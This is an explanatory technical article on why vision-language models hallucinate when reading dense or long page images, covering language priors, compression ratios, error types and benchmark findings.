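# Hallucination in Vision-Language Models on Long or Dense Images, and Whether Splitting the Image Reduces It

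## How vision-language models read a page and what counts as a hallucination

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use them to transcribe scans, pull figures out of invoices, and answer questions about charts and photographs. Some developers also draw long texts as images for a model to read, because the images can take less computation to process than the words. In all of these uses, the model sometimes writes something the image does not support, which researchers call hallucination. Hallucination is harder to avoid and catch in long documents and crowded pages because the print is small, there is a lot of it, and few people check the answer against the page. One possible remedy is to split the image into smaller pieces for the model to read.

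*TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical case. Ten AI agents (models that can search files and call other software) were given questions about scanned volumes of U.S. Treasury accounts. One question asked for the combined balance of the states' unemployment trust fund accounts on June 30, 1945. The correct answer, $6,679,298,407.45, is in a single cell of a dense table on page 668 of a 766-page file. Each agent tried three times. Eleven of the thirty attempts gave the correct figure, and sixteen gave $6,679,296,407.45 because a faint 8 in the scan looks like a 6.

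The wrong figure looks plausible because it has the right number of digits and the right cents, and is off by only 2,000 dollars. Subtracting the withdrawals from the receipts on the page gives the correct balance, so the error could have been caught. It is unclear which program made the mistake. The agents got most of their text from a hosted reader, separate software that turns scans into text, so the 6 may have come from there. Misread digits are common. They were the main cause of 36% of the failed attempts in the test, and they affected 7% of answers on clear scans and 56% on very blurry ones.

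### From pixels to an answer

The image encoder, a neural network, divides an image's grid of pixels into small squares called patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. A smaller component, the projector, converts these vectors into visual tokens, which are vectors of the kind that the language part of the model uses for words. Each visual token stands for one or more patches. The language part, or decoder, then writes text based on the visual tokens and the user's question. In *OCR in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of these systems, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out that early encoders, designed for photographs of scenes, worked on images of 224 to 384 pixels and could miss small characters or fine table lines. (OCR stands for optical character recognition, the older name for turning pictures of text into text.) The decoder has no access to details that the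 encoder loses.

The decoder writes one text token at a time, a text token being a word or a fragment of one. Write I for the instruction, V for the page images and r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on for the tokens of the response R. Then the probability of the whole response is

P(R | I, V) = P(r₁ | I, V) × P(r₂ | I, V, r₁) × P(r₃ | I, V, r₁, r₂) × …

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) train *Glyph*, a system that reads long texts as page images, to assign a higher probability to each correct next token, given the images and the correct tokens before it.

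In the formula, every token depends on both the image and the words already written, so the model's language prior (the probabilities it would assign to words regardless of the image) influences every step. The decoder also always produces a next token, even when the image is unclear. If the visual tokens don't settle whether a digit is a 6 or an 8, the decoder splits its probability between them and then writes one, and the text shows no sign of the uncertainty. No step in the basic procedure checks the finished number against the pixels.

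Traditional text-recognition systems mostly find the lines of text and then classify what is in them, which limits how far their output can depart from the page. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, compared five vision-language models with traditional systems on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. Only the vision-language models made certain errors, such as repeating text endlessly or writing in the wrong script.

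### How much text a visual token carries

A page gets a limited number of visual tokens, and the amount of text that each must carry varies a great deal. The compression ratio measures this:

r = N_text / N_visual

Here N_text is the number of text tokens in a passage, and N_visual is the number of visual tokens the model uses to represent the same passage as an image.

An image of 896 by 896 pixels filled with 12-pixel type holds about 2,000 text tokens, according to *VTCBench* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models from Alibaba, divides this image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, 64 across and 64 down, for a total of 4,096. It then merges each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token, which leaves 1,024. The ratio of text tokens to visual tokens, r, is therefore 2,000 / 1,024, or about 2.

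Each of those visual tokens covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels. If a text token is four characters, a common rule of thumb for English, that square holds about eight characters across two lines of print. The ratio r depends on the model as well as the page. The newer Qwen3-VL encodes the same image as 784 visual tokens, for an r of about 2.55, and Google's Gemma 3 encodes it as 256, for an r of about 8.

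Doubling the font size cuts the ratio r to about a quarter. The area of a letter grows with the square of the font size, so the amount of text that fits on a page of fixed size is proportional to 1 / size². If the number of visual tokens stays the same, r falls in the same proportion, so the font size scales roughly with √(1/r). Halving r requires letters √2, or about 1.4, times as large, such as 17 pixels instead of 12. This approximation ignores margins and spacing, but for 16-pixel type it predicts 2,000 × (12/16)², or 1,125, text tokens per image, close to the roughly 1,100 that Zhao and colleagues counted.

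A low r does not guarantee a correct reading. It says only how thinly the model has spread the text over its visual tokens.

### Hallucination and its neighbours

A hallucination is output that the model presents as read or seen in the image but that the image does not support. A misreading is a hallucination that gets real content wrong, for example by changing a digit or word. Other failures also produce bad answers but are not hallucinations, and an imagined invoice helps to tell them apart. It lists 40 brackets for £500.00, 25 hinges for £450.00 and 6 door closers for £408.00, with a total of £1,358.00 and no due date.

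| The model's output | What is wrong with it | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The hinges come to £480.00. | The 5 has turned into an 8. | Hallucination (misreading) |
| Payment is due on 30 June. | The invoice has no due date. | Hallucination (invented content) |
| A transcript with brackets, door closers and total | The hinges are missing. | Omission |
| The total is not readable enough to report. | The total is legible, and the user gets no answer. | Refusal |
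| Hinges at £450.00 and door closers at £408.00 make £848.00. | Both amounts are right, but the sum is £858.00. | Faulty inference |

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Larger letters might correct a misreading of £450.00 as £480.00, but they will not correct an error in addition. Omissions and refusals also have to be counted separately, because a method could reduce hallucination simply by making the model write less. Li and colleagues' definition of faithful transcription requires the output to be complete and every element in it to be verifiable from the image.

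*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) found errors similar to the invoice errors when it tested 58 models on transcribing generated business documents. One model changed the total on a bill of lading from 426,370.00 to 420,370.00 while copying the amount in words correctly. Another omitted the amount of 3,845.00 from the total row of a medical bill. A third misread clearly legible print, turning revenue growth of +11% into 112% on an unevenly lit image, though it got the same figure right on two other images of the page.

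Some errors are harder to classify, and researchers define hallucination differently. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition. It counts a letter mistaken for a similar one on a damaged page as an ordinary recognition error, and reserves "hallucination" for linguistically plausible text that has no visual evidence behind it. This usefully separates misreading from guessing, but the output often does not show which occurred. If a model writes 6 in place of 8, the cause may be a blurred stroke, the decoder's expectations or both, and almost any digit is plausible in the middle of a balance. Anyone who relies on the figure is equally misled either way, which is a reason to use the wide definition and treat misreading as a named type of hallucination.

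*HalluScope* (2026), by contrast, counts reasoning errors as hallucinations too, including mistakes in comparing quantities in the image. But *Journey Before Destination* (2025), which examines models that write out their reasoning, distinguishes steps that extract information from the image from steps that reason about information already extracted. Only the extraction steps can be faithful or unfaithful to the image. On that view, the £848.00 is an arithmetic mistake, and calling it a hallucination would hide that the model read the page correctly.

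A model can also read a value correctly but attach it to the wrong thing. *CC-OCR V2* (2026) describes models that recognise the values in a table but assign them to the wrong row or column headers, and *FinanceComplexQA* (2026) found systems that retrieve the right table but read the wrong row. If a model says that the hinges cost £408.00, and the invoice gives that number for something else, the error is a misreading. A response is no longer a refusal if it makes a claim about the image. For example, saying that the invoice shows no total is a false claim, because the invoice does show one.

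Conversely, an answer can be wrong even though the image supports it. In one of the Treasury tables, the printed subtotal for a Census Bureau account is $50,521,194.74, but the account's rows add up to $50,531,194.75. Tambi and colleagues asked for a percentage based on this subtotal. Eight of thirty attempts used the misprinted figure and failed, but these errors were not hallucinations because the figure was in the table.

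### Counting errors in a transcript

The usual measure of transcription quality is the character error rate. It counts the character substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) needed to correct a transcript and divides them by the length N of the true text:

character error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, give the same formula for words and apply it to characters in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. (VLM is short for vision-language model.)

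The correct amount on the bill of lading, 426,370.00, has ten characters. The transcript 420,370.00 needs one substitution, so its character error rate is 1/10, or 10%. If a different model writes 426,370.00 USD, the amount is right, but correcting the transcript requires deleting four characters, including the space, so the rate is 40%. The harmless transcript therefore has four times the error rate of the one that is wrong by 6,000 dollars. On a page of 2,000 characters, the wrong digit would add only 0.05 percentage points to the error rate.

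An average error rate can also hide how a model fails. Gardella and colleagues transcribed 175 page images from a microfilm archive of the Uruguayan dictatorship. Qwen 3.6, a vision-language model run in its reasoning mode, had a median character error rate of 1.72%, against 5.74% for docTR, a traditional system. But Qwen's mean error rate was higher, at 11.17% against 10.23%, because it failed badly on a few pages. Character error rate also doesn't distinguish an omitted line from an invented one of the same length. In lists of names, some of them clearly legible, the researchers found transcriptions that added people who were not in the document. This is about the worst error possible in an archive of human rights cases, but it barely changes the error rate because a name is only a few characters long.

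Question-answering tests count right answers, so misreading, missed evidence and bad arithmetic may all lower the same score. Object-recognition tests measure how well a model identifies what is in a photograph, and usually involve no reading. A method that does well on one kind of test may not help on another.

### Distance, and the case for smaller pieces

Many of the hard questions are long-range, meaning that the pieces of information the model needs are far apart. On a single page, a footnote at the bottom may change the meaning of a number at the top, and the model can be certain of the faint digit in the 1945 table only after checking other columns. The information may also be spread over many pages. Cheng and colleagues give the example of *Jane Eyre*, which takes about 240,000 text tokens, or about 80,000 visual tokens when their software renders it as pages (an r of 3). To answer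 a question about who helps Jane after she leaves Thornfield, the model must find the right passage in the whole book. Finally, a chain of reasoning about an image can be long. *Journey Before Destination* notes that an early mistake in perceiving the image can spread through the reasoning that follows, even if that reasoning is sound.

A region is any part of an image that a system handles separately. A tile is one cell of a fixed grid laid over the image regardless of its content. A crop is a region cut out because of what it contains, such as a paragraph or a table. A thumbnail is a reduced copy of the whole image, which many systems add to give the model the overall layout.

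The compression ratio shows why splitting the page might help. If the 896-pixel page was a reduced copy of a sharper scan, we can cut the scan into quarters and give the model each quarter at 896 by 896 pixels. The letters are then twice as tall, and 4,096 visual tokens, four times as many as before, carry the same 2,000 text tokens, so r falls from about 2 to about 0.5. If the scan was no sharper than the copy, the enlargement only magnifies the blur. The extra visual tokens require more computation, and the cuts can separate related content. A vertical cut through the invoice could leave the word "hinges" in one piece and £450.00 in another. A question about the hinges then has a cross-region dependency, because answering it requires both pieces and the link between them. Does reading smaller pieces reduce unsupported output, and how much of the gain is lost to extra computation, omitted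 content and broken links?

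## Unclear text filled in from knowledge of language

When the visual tokens leave a word unclear, the decoder's language prior determines which word it outputs. Bayes' rule shows how the decoder can replace the printed word with one that has a higher prior probability, even when the image matches the printed word better.

Suppose the customer's name on an invoice is Smyth, and Smith is 50 times as common. The odds between the two readings are

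P(Smyth | image) / P(Smith | image) = [P(image | Smyth) / P(image | Smith)] × [P(Smyth) / P(Smith)]

The first factor on the right is how many times better the image fits Smyth than Smith, and the second is the prior odds, 1/50. On a sharp scan, the image might fit Smyth 10,000 times better, which makes the odds 200 to 1 for Smyth, the printed name. On a blurred scan, it might fit only 5 times better, which makes the odds 1 to 10 and gives Smith a probability of about 91%. The image still favors Smyth, but too weakly to outweigh the prior. If the name is illegible, the image favors neither name and the odds stay at 1 to 50.

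Training pushes the decoder towards the answer this calculation would give, though the decoder doesn't run it as a separate step. Training raises the probability of each correct next token, and a smudged "Sm?th" on an ordinary page is usually Smith, so the decoder tends to guess Smith even when the name is Smyth. The prior has less effect on digits, because nothing in the language makes £450.00 much more likely than £480.00. It seldom changes the reading of a legible digit, but it also can't help the decoder read a blurred one.

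### DeepSeek-OCR on text that makes no sense

DeepSeek-OCR is a useful test case because its developers set out to use very few visual tokens. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) proposes storing long texts, such as old chat history, as compact page images. The model's Tiny mode shrinks a page to 512 by 512 pixels and represents it with 64 visual tokens. Small mode uses 640 by 640 pixels and 100 tokens, and Base mode uses 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and 256 tokens. For a page of 900 text tokens, the compression ratio r is about 14 in Tiny mode, 9 in Small and 3.5 in Base.

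The developers tested Tiny and Small on 100 English pages from Fox, a collection of document pages with known text. Precision, roughly the share of the output that matches the page, was about 97% where r was below 10 and about 60% where r was close to 20. The developers suggested that precision fell because longer documents have more complex layouts and their letters blur at low resolution.

In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of that precision comes from the image by removing language cues from the text. They used 112 English Fox pages of 600 to 2,500 text tokens. On the original images, they got almost the same results as DeepSeek (58.7% against 59.1% for pages of 1,200 to 1,300 tokens in Tiny mode). They then drew the known text of each page as a clean new image, altered the text in several ways, and drew it again.

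| Text on the page | Tiny, precision (%) | Small, precision (%) | Base, precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 88.0 | 95.2 | 97.9 |
| Key words replaced with absurd ones | 76.8 | 91.6 | 97.3 |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.1 | 88.1 | 93.8 |
| All letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7 | 86.6 | 94.0 |
| Random strings of 2 to 10 letters | 19.8 | 42.1 | 61.7 |

One of the altered sentences contained the words "has already been breadboxed in other whispers of the Squeaker". The original had "published", "issues" and "Speaker". DeepSeek-OCR wrote "Square" for "Squeaker" and, later in the sentence, "rebroadcast" for "rebound". Both outputs begin with the same letters as the printed word but have a more usual ending, as one would expect if the model took the start of the word from the image and filled in the rest from its language prior. When letters were swapped, the model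 restored "ayreadl" to "already". When letters were shuffled, it turned "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", into "expected". Although "already" looks like a helpful correction and "expected" looks like a blunder, in both cases the model wrote a word that was not on the page.

If precision counts whole words, misspelling one word in ten should lower it by about 10 points when the model copies none of the misspelled words as printed, and should not change it when the model copies them all. Precision fell by 10 to 11 points in Tiny mode and about 4 in Base mode, so Base mode probably reproduced more than half of the misspelled words as printed.

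### What the random strings prove

Liang and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy in the compressed modes comes from "linguistic hallucination, not visual recognition". The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because random mixed-case strings are unlike almost anything in the training data. A decoder could receive good information about the letters and still be bad at writing such unfamiliar sequences. The absurd substitutions are a milder test because the new words still look like English. They lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points in Base mode, so the model hardly needs a sentence to make sense when it has enough visual tokens.

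Scoring may also widen the gap. If precision counts whole words, one wrong letter makes the whole string count as wrong. A model that gets each letter right 92% of the time would get a six-letter string right 0.92⁶, or 61%, of the time, which is about the Base score. Random text is also harder to compress in principle. A letter drawn from 52 upper- and lower-case forms carries log₂ 52, or 5.7, bits of information, while a letter of ordinary English carries roughly one bit because the surrounding letters make it mostly predictable. A system built to store English can reasonably rely on that predictability.

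Comparing the modes gives a firmer result because all three use the same decoder and kind of text. Unfamiliarity alone therefore can't explain why scores on random strings are so much higher in Base than in Tiny. From Base to Tiny, scores fell 42 points on random strings but only 10 on clean text. The image lost a great deal of detail, and the language prior made up for most of that loss on clean text. DeepSeek's 97% is a fair description of ordinary English prose but a poor guide to serial numbers, rare names or misspellings. Liang and colleagues did not test dense tables, formulas or code, where the prior helps less.

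On the same pages, PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system, scored 94.4% on clean text and 89.5% on random strings. Qwen2.5-VL did better on clean text but far worse on random strings. Its 7-billion-parameter version fell from 98.1% to 46.9%, and its 72-billion-parameter version fell from 98.7% to 56.8%. Extreme compression probably doesn't explain these drops, since the Qwen models used almost 4,000 visual tokens per page when Wei and colleagues tested them on another set of documents.

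The evidence for traditional systems comes from PaddleOCR-v5 alone, because the other one in the comparison, MinerU, treated each page as a single block and scored below 10% even on clean text. The 3-billion-parameter version of MonkeyOCR scored 80.0% on random strings, well above the other models grouped as reading a page in one go. But Wei and colleagues list a smaller version of MonkeyOCR as a pipeline, meaning a system with separate steps for finding text and reading it. If that classification is right, reading a page in pieces may itself make a model rely less on its knowledge of language.

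The dissection also includes a question-answering test, but the results are weak evidence about the model's vision. DeepSeek-OCR answered about 20% of four-option questions correctly from page images, but its decoder answered only 27.7% correctly even when given the true text, and the developers never trained the model as a chatbot.

Liang and colleagues ran a more informative test on longer texts. They rendered increasingly long stretches of generated stories as images, and precision reached zero in every mode between 8,500 and 10,500 text tokens. The decoder may account for part of that limit, since DeepSeek trained it on sequences of 8,192 tokens. But errors began with much shorter texts. At 2,500 tokens in Base mode, "Xingfu Road" became "Yingxiu Road". At 3,000 tokens it became "Kingfisher Road", and the story opened with an invented sentence about the growth of the Internet.

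### The prior at work on historical documents

Karamolegkou and colleagues repeated the scrambling test in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When they scrambled the letters as much as possible, the character error rates of the five vision-language models rose by 12.6 to 42.5 percentage points in Greek and by 10.6 to 26.2 in Arabic. Those of the two traditional systems in each language rose by 2.5 to 6.1 points. Shuffling whole words without changing their spelling raised no model's error rate by more than 1.7 points. Expectations about spelling therefore seem to matter much more than expectations about sentences, which fits the Base results for DeepSeek-OCR. The researchers add the same caution about unfamiliar letter sequences.

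On the real scans, the vision-language models' misreadings were more often valid words, which a spelling checker won't catch. In Greek, 27% of their misreadings were valid words, compared with 17% and 21% for the traditional systems. In Arabic, 45% were, compared with 22% and 34%.

A wrong word that happens to be a real one could still come from a visual mistake. To separate the two causes, Karamolegkou and colleagues computed the probability of each token t twice, with and without the image:

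gain(t) = log P(t | image, prompt) − log P(t | prompt)

A gain near zero means that the decoder would have been about as likely to write the token without seeing the page. When olmOCR-2-7B, a model trained for transcription, replaced one Greek word with another, the median gain was 0.17, so the image had made the wrong token only about 1.2 times as likely (e^0.17). For Qwen3-VL-8B the median was 1.97, a factor of about 7. Its wrong words therefore depended much more on the image, which shows that similar-looking errors can have different causes.

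A method called M3ID roughly subtracts a model's language prior by boosting the decoder's scores for each token with the image and subtracting a fraction of its scores without it. This lowered the median character error rates of the two Qwen models by 1.1 and 1.7 points in Greek, but raised them by 7.8 and 2.9 points in Arabic, where the prior was evidently helping the models read the text correctly.

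Blur can't explain some of the models' errors on the Uruguayan archive. Gardella and colleagues found that models replaced the names of people and countries with different ones, mostly where the print was clearly legible. The models also corrected the typists' spelling, though inconsistently. Qwen 3.6, for example, corrected "avejas" but not "permamentes". In one region with no recoverable text, different models supplied different plausible words, although the prompt had told them to mark unreadable text as illegible.

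Qwen could make errors like this and still have a low median error rate. On a page of 2,000 characters, a rate of 1.72% is about 34 characters, enough to replace several surnames.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PP-OCRv6* that a different kind of decoder could avoid the problem. Their system, the successor to PaddleOCR-v5, predicts all the characters in a line of text in parallel instead of one token at a time. On their own hallucination test, the largest version, with 34.5 million parameters, gave correct output without invented text 93.2% of the time. Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 scored 85.0%, Qwen3-VL-235B 80.6%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 78.0% and MiniMax-M3 72.6%.

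The developers attribute the gap to the way their system decodes, but the smallest PP-OCRv6 decodes the same way and scored 86.8%, less than two points above Kimi, so size and training must matter as well. The developers also chose the test images and say little about them, so someone else needs to confirm the ranking. The 93.2% score also falls short of the "absence of text hallucination" that Zhang and colleagues claim for specialised systems.

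### When the guess is right

The language prior often helps. On the Uruguayan documents, Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode had a median word error rate of 5.0%, while no traditional system got below 22%. Karamolegkou and colleagues also had a language model correct finished transcripts without seeing the pages, so it had only the text and its prior to work from. This reduced errors for four of the seven Greek systems but increased them for six of the seven Arabic ones.

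In *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) try to improve models at this kind of restoration. On a blurred medicine bottle, they explain, a model needs its knowledge of language to read "Dosage" when the D and the g can't be told apart from other letters. They paid people to film packaging, books and labels while walking backwards, so that the sharp first frame showed the correct text for the blurred later ones. They then trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL on the frames and called the result Hawkeye.

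Every word in 1,331 held-out frames was classified as read correctly, missed or misread, and the words that the model inserted were also counted. The misread column below is what remains after subtracting the correct and missed words from the total.

| Model | Correct | Missed | Misread | Inserted, per 100 true words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 57% | 24% | 19% | 183 |
| Hawkeye 4B | 70% | 15% | 15% | 80 |
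| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 24% | 15% | 126 |
| Hawkeye 8B | 70% | 18% | 12% | 60 |

Hawkeye found more of the text and misread less of it. The larger fall in inserted words came mostly from fewer repetition loops. When Tang and Shin excluded those loops, in frames with letters no taller than 20 pixels, the words Hawkeye wrote were no more likely to be in the true text than the untrained model's. The share of words absent from the true text was 26.6% for Hawkeye 4B and 26.5% for the untrained 4B model. For the 8B models, it was 24.7% for Hawkeye and 21.4% for the untrained model, a difference within the margin of error.

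OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did about as well as Hawkeye 8B over the whole test, scoring 0.719 against 0.730. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure the overlap between the words the model wrote and the true words. GPT-6 Astra was clearly better on a separate set of photographs (0.773 against 0.655) and worse on text of 20 pixels or less. It wrote nothing for 7.4% of the small-text frames, which the instructions allowed when no text was legible.

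The older GPT-5 left 14.5% of the frames blank, but only 6.3% of the words it did write were absent from the true text, compared with at least 15.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the frames GPT-5 left blank contain words that another model could have read. For a medicine label, missing some words may be better than inventing others.

One of Tang and Shin's showcase examples illustrates the risk. From a small image of a nutrition label, the base model wrote only the heading and the calories, while Hawkeye produced the whole panel, with amounts and percentages. The panel is perfectly formatted, but it lists 35 grams of carbohydrate in a 20-gram serving. At least one of those numbers must be wrong, and the output doesn't show which.

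Hawkeye's training may have encouraged such guesses. Each video had one transcript for all its frames, so the transcript for a blurred frame could include text that was no longer visible in it. Training would then have rewarded the model for guessing the missing words correctly, as Tang and Shin acknowledge.

### Tests that a good guess can pass

Because the likely answer is usually correct, a model can score well on a test without using much of the image. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Seeing without Looking* using POPE, a popular hallucination test that asks whether an object, such as a baseball glove, is in a photograph. Deleting a random 75% of the visual tokens lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about 3%. However, the deleted tokens could simply have been redundant, because the encoder mixes information from different patches before the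 deletion.

When the researchers blacked out an object's exact pixels in the photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B still answered yes 94% of the time, down from 99%. The remaining outline may have revealed what the object was. Blacking out a whole rectangle around the object lowered the figure to 84%. In another version, the researchers replaced the object with an unrelated one, so the correct answer was always no. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to 63% of these questions, and the best model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to 27%.

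Without an image, the models' accuracy fell close to chance, so they were using the photographs. They seem to have relied on the rest of the scene, since a baseball field makes a glove likely whether or not one is visible. This expectation comes partly from the image, so it differs from a language prior, but it leads to the same kind of error.

Lan and colleagues also computed log P(yes) − log P(no) for each yes-or-no question. The margin shrank as they removed evidence, but often did not cross zero, so the model gave the same answer with less certainty. Adding "unknown" as a third option helped only some models. When noise made up 75% of the image, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time and LLaVA never did. With no image, six of the seven models almost never chose it.

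## Evidence missed or unused on long and dense pages

A model can also answer wrongly when every letter on the page is legible. To answer a question about a long document, it has to find the right passage, avoid similar ones and connect the passage to the question. VTCBench, Zhao and colleagues' test of long texts rendered as page images, helps separate these steps.

In its retrieval task, the images show a long run of essays with a sentence hidden among them, such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 2026". The model has to report the number. Harder versions contain several hidden numbers or require the model to report two at once. In the reasoning task, the hidden sentence shares almost no words with the question. For example, a book mentions a vegan guest named Katie, and the question is which character can't eat fish. In the memory task, the questions are about long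 chat histories, and some depend on several messages or on the order of events.

The retrieval and reasoning texts are 1,000 to 32,000 text tokens long, with the hidden sentence placed at 11 depths from start to end. Models turn the same image into different numbers of visual tokens, so Zhao and colleagues adjusted the font size for each model to keep the compression ratio r at 2.

| Model and input | Retrieval, 1,000 tokens (%) | Retrieval, 32,000 (%) | Reasoning, 1,000 (%) | Reasoning, 32,000 (%) |
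|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, text | 98.9 | 95.6 | 94.2 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, images | 97.2 | 81.3 | 23.3 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, images | 89.0 | 76.5 | 52.8 | 9.5 |
| Glyph, images | 91.5 | 75.7 | 40.1 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5, images | 81.9 | 57.2 | 58.7 | 22.7 |

Qwen3-VL-235B scored 97.2% on retrieval from the shortest texts, so it could evidently read the pages. On reasoning questions about texts of the same length, it scored 23.3%, while Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that received the text itself, scored 94.2%. Qwen3-VL-235B had very little to search through, since 1,000 text tokens take up about 500 visual tokens at this compression ratio, less than one full image.

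Performance fell on longer texts both for models that read images and for models that read text, so part of the loss on long documents is unrelated to vision. On reasoning, Qwen3-8B, reading the text directly, fell to 17.5% at 32,000 tokens, below the 22.7% GPT-5 scored from images.

Comparing Qwen3-VL-235B with Qwen3-8B also changes both the model and the type of input, so either could explain the gap. *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing Qwen3-VL-8B on both text and images, and still found a gap. Across all lengths, the model scored 99.2% on retrieval from text and 74.5% from images. On reasoning, it scored 37.3% from text and 6.0% from images.

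### Small type, tight spacing and the middle of the text

Zhao and colleagues changed the font size for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on texts of 1,000 tokens.

| Font size (pixels) | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (%) | 73.6 | 86.1 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Reasoning (%) | 20.0 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 36.7 | 39.1 | 46.4 |

Retrieval was nearly perfect at a text size of 14 pixels, but reasoning kept improving up to 20 pixels. Larger text apparently helps a model reason about sentences it can already find.

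Increasing the line height from 1.2 to 2 times the font size also raised reasoning scores, from 36.7% to 50.2% with 16-pixel letters. This looks like an effect of reduced crowding, since the letters did not change, but the extra visual tokens could also explain it, because wider spacing spreads the same text over about two-thirds more image area. The experiment did not separate the two effects. Most changes to font and colour made little difference.

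Denser pages also lower retrieval scores when the text length stays the same. When every model got identical pages in 12-pixel type, the compression ratio for Qwen3-VL-235B rose from 2 to 2.55, and its retrieval score at 32,000 tokens fell from 81.3% to 58.5%. For GPT-5, the ratio rose to 3.17, and its retrieval score at 1,000 tokens fell from 81.9% to 45.6%.

Accuracy also depends on the evidence's position in the text. With texts of 16,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-72B correctly answered more than 40% of the reasoning questions when the hidden sentence was at the very start or end, but as few as 3.4% when it was near the middle. Text-only models also tend to miss information in the middle of long inputs, so the weakness probably comes at least partly from the decoder.

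In *SynthDocBench*, Verma, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in newer models. They generated 200 reports averaging 51 pages, gave models only the page images, and asked 1,788 questions about the text and charts. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72.5% correctly, Qwen3.5-VL-122B 65.5% and GPT-5.4 42.3%. On questions about a single chart, the middle third of the report was the hardest for five of the eight models. Qwen3.5-VL-122B had the steepest drop, from 82.0% in the first third to 63.5% in the middle.

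This evidence for a position effect is weaker than VTCBench's. Each third had only about 200 questions, so GPT-5.4's two-point drop could easily be chance. Each chart also stayed in one place, so the charts in the middle may simply have been harder to read. VTCBench rules out that explanation for its own result because it moved the same sentence through the same text.

### Distractors, refusals and invented values

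Some of the errors in VTCBench are plainly hallucinations. For example, one question asks for the magic number for "long-context", which is 2026. Models sometimes output 2025, which is the page's number for "distracting-information".

Similar but irrelevant text in an image can make a model's answers much less accurate. *Magnifying What Matters* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from two paragraphs. It scored answers by F1, which measures their word overlap with the correct answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The model scored 67.0 when the image contained only the two relevant paragraphs, 39.4 when it also contained eight irrelevant ones, and 30.7 when it contained 64 irrelevant ones. Most of the drop came with the first eight, so the presence of competing text seems to matter more than the amount.

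In other cases, models quoted the right sentence but failed to draw the conclusion, which is faulty inference rather than hallucination. For example, they reported that Katie was a vegan but did not infer that she couldn't eat fish.

Qwen3-VL-235B failed differently, often replying to reasoning questions that no character fitted or that the information was not there. Zhao and colleagues counted these replies as refusals, which made up 61% to 66% of the model's answers at every length. The researchers suspect that the model relies too heavily on finding the question's own words in the text.

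The refusals account for most of the model's low score, but not for its decline. If we subtract the correct answers and the refusals from the total, and assume no reply was both, other wrong answers made up about 11% of replies at 1,000 tokens and 28% at 32,000. The model gave more of these wrong answers as the text got longer, but did not refuse more. Any wrong name among them is a hallucination.

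Even some of the replies counted as refusals are probably hallucinations, because a reply such as "no character in this text avoids fish" makes a false claim about the page. Zhao and colleagues don't report such replies separately.

The most common error in the generated reports was an invented chart value. Verma and colleagues found that models gave plausible numbers that were not in the chart, especially when charts were dense or showed several series. These are reading errors, unlike many of the errors on VTCBench's reasoning questions.

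### Text that models can read but not use

Reading pages as images need not lower a model's score much. Zhao and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on VTCBench-Wild, a set of 2,200 questions on pages that vary in font, size and spacing. It scored 87.6% from images and 89.3% from text. On the reasoning questions, it scored 97.6% from images, compared with 14.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B. Gemini's largest loss was on the chat histories, where it scored 58.0% from images and 64.7% from text.

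Models released since then still tend to do somewhat worse when problems are given as images rather than text, even when the problems are short. In *Seeing Isn't Enough*, Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026) rendered graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond test as images. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 82.0% on text to 77.8% on images, Qwen3.6-27B from 73.9% to 65.6%, and Gemma 4 31B from 76.1% to 66.0%. On easier mathematics problems, the three models lost only two to three points.

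Lau and colleagues checked whether misreading was to blame by having the older Qwen3-VL-8B transcribe each mathematics problem and then solve it from its own transcript. It scored 76.4% from the transcript, 75.5% from the original text and 70.9% directly from the image. The model could read the problems well enough to solve them, but it used the words less well when it received them as visual tokens.

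Lau and colleagues also stress that 92% of the model's wrong answers from images came with a correct transcription. This is weaker evidence than the improvement from transcribing first, because nearly all the model's answers, right or wrong, came with a correct transcription (484 of 500).

*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger version of this gap on school mathematics. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of the problems when they were given as text and 30.7% when they were given as images. When it transcribed the image first and solved the problem in a separate step, it solved 94.8%. The paper attributes the loss mainly to models skipping steps in their working, because their outputs were 5 to 19 times shorter when the problem came as an image.

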